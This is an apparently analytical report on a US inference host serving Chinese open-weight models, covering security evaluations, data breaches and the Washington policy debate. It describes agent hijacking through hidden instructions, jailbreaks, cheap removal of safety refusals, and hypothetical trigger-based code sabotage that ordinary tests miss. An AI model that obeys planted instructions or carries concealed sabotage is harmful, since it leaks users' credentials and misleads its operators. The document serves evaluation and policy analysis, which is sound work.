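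The computing cost is probably modest. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of stripping the safety limits from Zhipu's newest open-weight model at a few thousand dollars, and removing political refusals is a similar job. Checking the result takes more work, because the customer has to test in every language it serves and make sure the training hasn't also removed refusals it wants to keep, such as refusals to help with fraud.

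Fireworks doesn't appear to alter or label political behaviour in the models it hosts. Its quality work aims to make Kimi on Fireworks match Kimi on Moonshot's service, and reproducing a model faithfully also preserves its political behaviour.

### Unsafe code, hijacking and misuse

Political bias matters little to a company that only uses a model to fix bugs. Insecure code and hijacking are greater concerns. In hijacking, an agent reads an email or document containing an attacker's hidden instructions and follows them.

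The evidence on code security is thin and mostly concerns DeepSeek. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 produced insecure code about 19% of the time, and more often when the prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. The increase could be an unintended side effect of political training, but the finding doesn't show that Kimi, Qwen or GLM would do the same.

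Findings on agent hijacking changed within a year. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading US models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

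GLM-5.2 did far better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the downloaded weights as an agent in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. Testers chose the strongest of 31 publicly known attacks for each scenario, and none succeeded. They then used an automated system to tailor attacks to each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models tested but not as long as the closed US models. A buyer who rejected GLM because of the DeepSeek results would be relying on evidence about another company's model.

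GLM-5.2 did less well on misuse, where the user has bad intentions. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals). (DeepSeek's R1-0528 had answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, while US models answered 8%.) But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws and had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did.

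Kimi K3 resembles GLM-5.2 here. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders.

Fireworks could close part of this gap by screening requests. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, the US models ran with their developers' extra protections, including separate classifiers that screen requests in some fields. The Chinese models ran without any, as they would on a company's own servers. CAISI didn't test the models on outside hosts, so its results may not match what a Fireworks customer would get. Screening at Fireworks would do little to stop a determined attacker, who can download the weights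 and run them elsewhere.

### Hidden triggers, and whether hosts should look for them

Ordinary tests can miss behaviour that appears only under rare conditions. A developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, could in principle make a model write flawed code only when its input contains a particular phrase, date or company name. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. None of the tests described above revealed such a trigger, but they weren't designed to find one.

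A tester who runs 10,000 typical coding requests and finds no sabotage can be about 95% confident that sabotage affects fewer than 3 in 10,000 such requests. But if the trigger is a phrase that appears in none of them, the model could sabotage every request that contains it and still pass the test. Testing therefore can't rule out a trigger, though it can reveal one if a tester happens to hit it. Researchers can also search the weights for suspicious patterns, but no current method can certify a model with trillions of parameters as clean. The same limits apply to American models, though buyers may have other reasons to trust their developers.

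There is still a good case for asking hosts to test the models they distribute. Fireworks chooses which models to offer, earns money from them and already has the hardware to test them, which few customers have. One round of tests would serve more than 10,000 customers. Because Fireworks launches models quickly, its tests could also inform customers before outside assessments are available. CAISI's assessment of GLM 5.2 is dated 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the model's launch on Fireworks, so early customers had to choose without those results.

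The government has sometimes been much slower to release test results. A former State Department official writing in Just Security recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then "languish[ed] internally for months". The assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after the model's launch, before the deadline for releasing the weights, but it covered only hacking ability.

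No available check is conclusive, so a host's approval could give customers false confidence, and the host has a commercial reason to approve models that sell. These are strong reasons not to label any model "safe", but they do little to weaken the case for publishing measurements. Fireworks could report how often known hijacking attacks succeed against each model, or how a model's answers differ between English and Chinese, without making any claim about hidden triggers. It could also confirm that its copy of the weights matches the published files, which would rule out tampering on the way to Fireworks but not anything the developer had put in them.

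### The October 2026 breaches

The most serious publicly known harm to Fireworks' customers came from intruders who broke into its systems twice in October 2026, not from a model. Nothing reported so far links the breaches to the Chinese origin of the models it serves.

Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October. Investigators from Unit 42, a security team at Palo Alto Networks, attributed it to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The group took account and billing information as well as secrets, meaning the keys and passwords that let software connect to other systems.

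The second intrusion began on 23 October, when attackers hit a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. A day later they used it to reach those machines. They took secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights belonging to some customers, according to *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026). Fireworks linked this attack to a group that resells stolen access to AI models, a business known as LLMjacking. Google's security researchers have seen victims incur fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day.

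Uber and Cursor were affected because they had given Fireworks access to data in their own systems. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts never went off. State filings show that at least 7,870 people were affected in three states (Bureau of AI, *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers*, 2026). Uber cut its data connections with Fireworks, offered the drivers free credit monitoring and said it had found no misuse of the data.

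The damage spread further at Cursor. A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks opened a store of coding agent traces, which are step-by-step records of an agent's work. Some traces still contained credentials, which led to a tampered version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the cache of Cursor's extension marketplace. Close cooperation, such as training Composer 2, depends on shared access, and David advises companies to limit what each vendor's key can open and which networks can use it.

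Notion, which makes workplace software, had used Fireworks to serve open-weight models inside its product and to classify conversations for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes how the known damage grew. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion about a stolen dataset that turned out to contain only synthetic test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there on 4 November. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the attackers might have customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed which data was affected, including Notion AI chat transcripts from Insights. Notion told the affected customers on 9 November, 16 days after the second intrusion.

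Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected. Most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where, but they could still expose users because people paste names and passwords into chats. Notion told affected customers to replace any credentials they had entered.

Fireworks' zero data retention policy covers only what the serving system stores, so an attacker who broke into that system later should have found no old chats. But the second intrusion reached development machines and datasets, and attackers could have taken these transcripts from conversations saved there, without intercepting live inference traffic.

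It is still unclear why Fireworks had saved them. The policy's exception for the Batch API may explain it, since classifying large numbers of chats is a typical batch job. But Notion doesn't say it had accepted the storage. According to Cornelißen, Fireworks had promised Notion by contract not to keep any data, and Notion writes on its help page that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Either Notion's jobs went through a service that stores data by design, despite the contract, or Fireworks kept copies that its own policy ruled out. Notion's notice is consistent with both explanations. Notion has disabled Insights while it investigates and no longer serves open-weight models through Fireworks.

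## Kimi K3 and the dispute in Washington

Notion responded to the breaches by taking its open-weight models off Fireworks. A federal ban could force all customers of US hosts to give up Chinese models. In 2026, officials and members of Congress considered several ways to restrict these models. As of early December, private American companies can still use them and US hosts can still sell them.

### The accusations against Moonshot

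In February 2026 American AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying their models' abilities through distillation. The three developers allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with American models, figures that the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) repeated in a letter to Anysphere, Cursor's parent company. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user could easily match. The developers also allegedly hid their locations behind proxy networks and replaced closed accounts within hours.

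*Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) acknowledges that distillation can be legitimate. The committees object to developers doing it through fake accounts and against the model owner's terms. In a memo of 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy backed the laboratories and described the campaigns as deliberate and industrial in scale.

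Kimi K3 came out in mid-July and performed close to the best American models. On 20 July Axios reported that officials had revived plans to restrict Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* lists measures that officials had considered earlier but paused over objections about their effect on the market. They included trade restrictions on more Chinese developers, an official advisory against using the models, and an executive order that would make US companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they host.

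Two days later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of breaking US export rules. Stan (2026) reported in *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3* that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used others in Thailand. The United States bars the sale of the GB300, an advanced Nvidia system, to Chinese companies. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had run a covert platform for distillation and had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. The claims rest on information that the US government says it holds, so outsiders can't easily check them. It is unclear whether Moonshot has publicly answered them.

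Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. His argument is about the remedy and doesn't rebut the claim about the chips. Nvidia has an interest in the outcome because companies that run open-weight models need hardware.

### What the House committees asked about hosts

The two Republican-chaired committees opened their joint inquiry on 29 April with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb, both Fireworks customers. They did not write to Fireworks itself, but in the Anysphere letter they requested all communications with "Moonshot AI, Fireworks AI, or any other intermediary" about the licensing, hosting and commercial terms of Kimi K2.5. Those documents would probably show whether a private contract excused Cursor from displaying the Kimi name.

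They also wanted Anysphere's contracts with every inference provider, including any zero-data-retention agreements, and a list of every exception that let a provider keep or reuse customers' code. Less than six months later, the Fireworks breaches also raised the question of whether a provider could keep or reuse Notion's chats.

The committees' letter to Airbnb was about its use of Qwen for customer service and did not name Fireworks. The committees asked whether Airbnb accessed each Chinese model through an API, ran it on its own servers or used a third-party inference provider, and whether it had tested the weights before using them.

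The inquiry reached DoorDash on 31 July. The company's co-founder had said it used Kimi K2.6 for simpler code-review work and an American model for harder tasks. The DoorDash letter does not name Fireworks either, but it asks where each model runs, where DoorDash got it and what cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file) DoorDash used to check the files. A host could supply that information fairly easily.

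By then the chairmen accepted that companies could reduce some data risks by running open weights on infrastructure they choose. They also wrote that evidence of distillation would not by itself show that a model contained malicious code. The letter calls on the federal government to "scrutinize" companies' reliance on Chinese models and to strengthen American alternatives. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) has the same passage but uses "reduce" instead of "scrutinize", which is a stronger aim.

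The committees published their findings on 20 November. Airbnb told them that it ran customised Qwen models on US servers, and that one of these models handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. According to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees said that US hosting substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Moolenaar had warned in April that Chinese companies could hand over data they collected from Airbnb and Anysphere. The November report put more weight on dependence, copied technology and the models' behaviour.

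Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) covers roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and finds no allegation in them that any of the three companies broke the law.

### What has happened since July

Most of the government's steps since July have been advice or proposals.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Three US security agencies accuse six Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation | Advisory only |
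| 1 October | House members introduce the China FIREWALL Act | Bill |
| By 15 October | Senate defence bill includes a Pentagon ban on many Chinese models | Draft provision |
| November | Commerce Department issues a rule on remote access to American AI technology | Binding, but aimed at Chinese developers' access |
| 20 November | House committees publish 12 recommendations | None |

By mid-October, the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese developer on its Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The Pentagon had named Alibaba a Chinese military company in June, but the committees told DoorDash that the designation did not prohibit private companies from using the models.

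The November rule could still affect Fireworks by slowing the developers it depends on. It restricts some advanced computing outside China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026), and Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using chips in Thailand. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not launch until 2027, and the gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Fireworks could therefore have fewer new models to offer, even if it keeps its promise to offer them within hours.

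American laboratories have also acted on their own. In October Anthropic described new limits on what users can extract from its models, and said these limits had cut the amount of extractable reasoning by 90 to 99%. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, suggested that such defences could reduce the need for the government to step in.

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships and the power to direct the inquiry. The Homeland Security Committee is permanent and could continue the inquiry under a Democratic chair. The Select Committee exists only by a resolution of the current House, so the new House would have to renew it. Any bill that has not become law by then, including the FIREWALL Act, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

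Democrats may well keep up the pressure, but with different priorities. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Ro Khanna, the Select Committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, had no permanent head and would not release its findings on how Chinese models manipulate content (Khanna, 2026). A procurement ban has support in both parties, since the FIREWALL Act's sponsors are a Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, and a Republican, Nick LaLota.

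### GLM and the Entity List

Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, and the House Homeland Security Committee confirmed its status in the November report. Fireworks nevertheless offered GLM 5.2 on the day of its release in June 2026.

This is possible because the Entity List controls what people send to a listed organisation. A US company needs a licence to send Zhipu goods, software or technology that American export rules cover. Fireworks can download the GLM files that Zhipu has published without sending Zhipu anything those rules cover.

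The listing would matter if Fireworks wanted to work closely with Zhipu. Fireworks would need a licence to ship Nvidia chips to Zhipu, and might need one to send it unpublished serving code to prepare for a new GLM release. The export rules generally don't cover code that anyone can download, so an open-source project can work more freely with a listed developer than a company with private software can.

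If the Commerce Department listed Moonshot, Fireworks could probably go on running Kimi as it does now, but early testing and joint engineering would become harder. Treasury sanctions could do much more damage. The Treasury Secretary said in July that the administration might consider sanctions or trade restrictions over distillation. If the Treasury froze Moonshot's assets and barred Americans from dealing with it, Fireworks could no longer pay Moonshot or keep a contract with it. Large hosts need a contract to sell Kimi K3, so Fireworks would probably have to withdraw it. The licence for the older Kimi K2.5 requires no such contract, so Fireworks would have a better chance of keeping that model.

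### Measures that would reach the host directly

To stop Fireworks from running GLM, the government would need a rule against using the model. The Commerce Department can restrict foreign adversaries' technology in US supply chains, and in 2024 it used that power to ban sales of Kaspersky's Russian antivirus software. A similar rule for AI models could prohibit Fireworks from offering GLM to anyone in the United States, even though Fireworks got the weights for free and runs them on American servers. The government would have to decide whether the rule also covered models that American companies had built from Chinese ones. Opponents would probably sue, because the emergency-powers law behind these rules exempts "informational materials", and that exemption helped block the first attempt to ban TikTok, in 2020. It is uncertain how courts would apply the exemption to model weights.

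A ban on government use would leave Fireworks free to sell to private customers. The FIREWALL Act would require federal agencies to remove Chinese models from their systems and to stop buying software that relies on them, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The Senate's defence provision applies only to the Pentagon but names ten companies, including Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba. It also covers models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation or compression. Composer 2 would almost certainly count, so the Pentagon could not use it even under Cursor's name. Fireworks would lose government work on these models and perhaps some private customers, since a software company that sells to both markets may prefer to maintain one product without Chinese components.

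Neither proposal had become law by mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the defence bill passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text. Some states have their own restrictions. Texas and New York, for example, banned DeepSeek from state government devices in 2025, but those bans don't affect a private company using a Chinese model through Fireworks.

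A disclosure requirement would be the easiest for Fireworks to meet. The House committees recommended a standard for tracing where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Fireworks already names the models it serves in its catalogue. Some of its customers would have more to change, because they sell adapted models under their own names. Cursor, for instance, would have had to tell buyers about Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2.

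The reported liability order is the hardest to assess because its effect depends on the wording. The October intrusions at Fireworks probably wouldn't be covered if companies were liable only for breaches that a Chinese model caused, but they might be if companies that host Chinese models were liable for any breach. The broader liability would give Fireworks a reason to drop the models even without a ban, or to charge more for them.

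### The case for restriction

The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that AI models could be harder to remove, since companies can rename them and build them into other products.

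DoorDash's experience only partly supports this argument. The company had deployed 25 families of Chinese models at a cost of at least $5,000 each. It estimated that replacing one, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months. But it could move most of its other uses almost immediately, which is very different from replacing equipment on thousands of radio towers.

The security argument has become stronger as the models have improved. The November report cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the report, someone with the weights could cheaply cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3 and 6%. But a ban on hosting would do little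 to stop attackers, who can run the model themselves. The finding is a better argument for improving defences, and perhaps for keeping these models out of sensitive systems, than for banning American companies from using them.

Supporters also object to rewarding developers for technology they may have copied. This argument was weaker before Kimi K3, since Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. Moonshot, however, has reportedly sought a share of large hosts' revenue from K3. If Kratsios is right about how Moonshot built the model, American customers may now be helping to pay a company that copied American models and used banned chips.

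### The case against restriction

Nearly 200 companies reportedly wrote to the White House to oppose restrictions. Startup founders urged President Trump in July not to cut off Chinese open-weight models, according to a Politico article cited in the committees' DoorDash letter. It is unclear whether Fireworks signed the companies' letter or has taken a public position. Fireworks has a commercial interest in keeping the models legal.

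Opponents point first to cost. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that running models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi had cut the company's AI spending nearly in half while its token use rose sharply. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that companies chose Chinese models mainly because they cost little and can be fine-tuned (*Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*, 2026).

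A ban would also remove some of the strongest competition to the large American laboratories. Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Few American open-weight models could replace the Chinese ones. In the ranking that the House committees used, the best American one placed tenth, behind six Chinese models. The choice is growing, though. The US startup Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October.

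Relying on closed American models carries risks too. In June a Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide. Five Democratic senators argued in August that such unpredictable decisions could push businesses towards Chinese models. Companies may also want a model they can control during an emergency. International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that a Chinese model, apparently GLM 5.2, helped contain a cyber incident involving OpenAI.

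The most practical objection to a ban is that nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Copies are spread across public sites and private servers, and a company can run one without an internet connection. A ban might therefore hurt law-abiding hosts while doing little to stop anyone determined to use the models.

This objection is strongest for small models and much weaker for Kimi K3. Most companies need a host to run K3, and the government could regulate a handful of US hosts fairly easily. A ban on hosting K3 would therefore work much better than a ban on possessing it. A hosting ban would also do the most harm to smaller companies that can't afford their own servers, while large ones might find a way around it.

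*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) rejects both a full ban and doing nothing. The House committees also did not recommend a general ban on private use. They proposed keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, and they called for more testing and support for American open-weight models. That approach fits the evidence better than a general ban, because the possible harm is much greater in a power grid's control system than in a tool that summarises support calls.

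### China's draft export controls

China could also stop the supply. Bresnick warned in August that a company building on Chinese models "could wake up one day" and find that Beijing had cut off updates. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

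The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Models Fireworks has already downloaded, such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, should therefore be safe. Future releases are less certain, because officials could still delay or refuse publication under the simplified licensing.

Licensed weights such as Qwen 3.7 Plus are more exposed to the draft controls. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreign customers' use of a model through a website, app or API. If such a model were restricted, Alibaba could still serve American customers from its own computers but might need permission to send the private weights to Fireworks. The rules would then favour the route that sends American companies' data to a Chinese developer, which US hosting is supposed to prevent.
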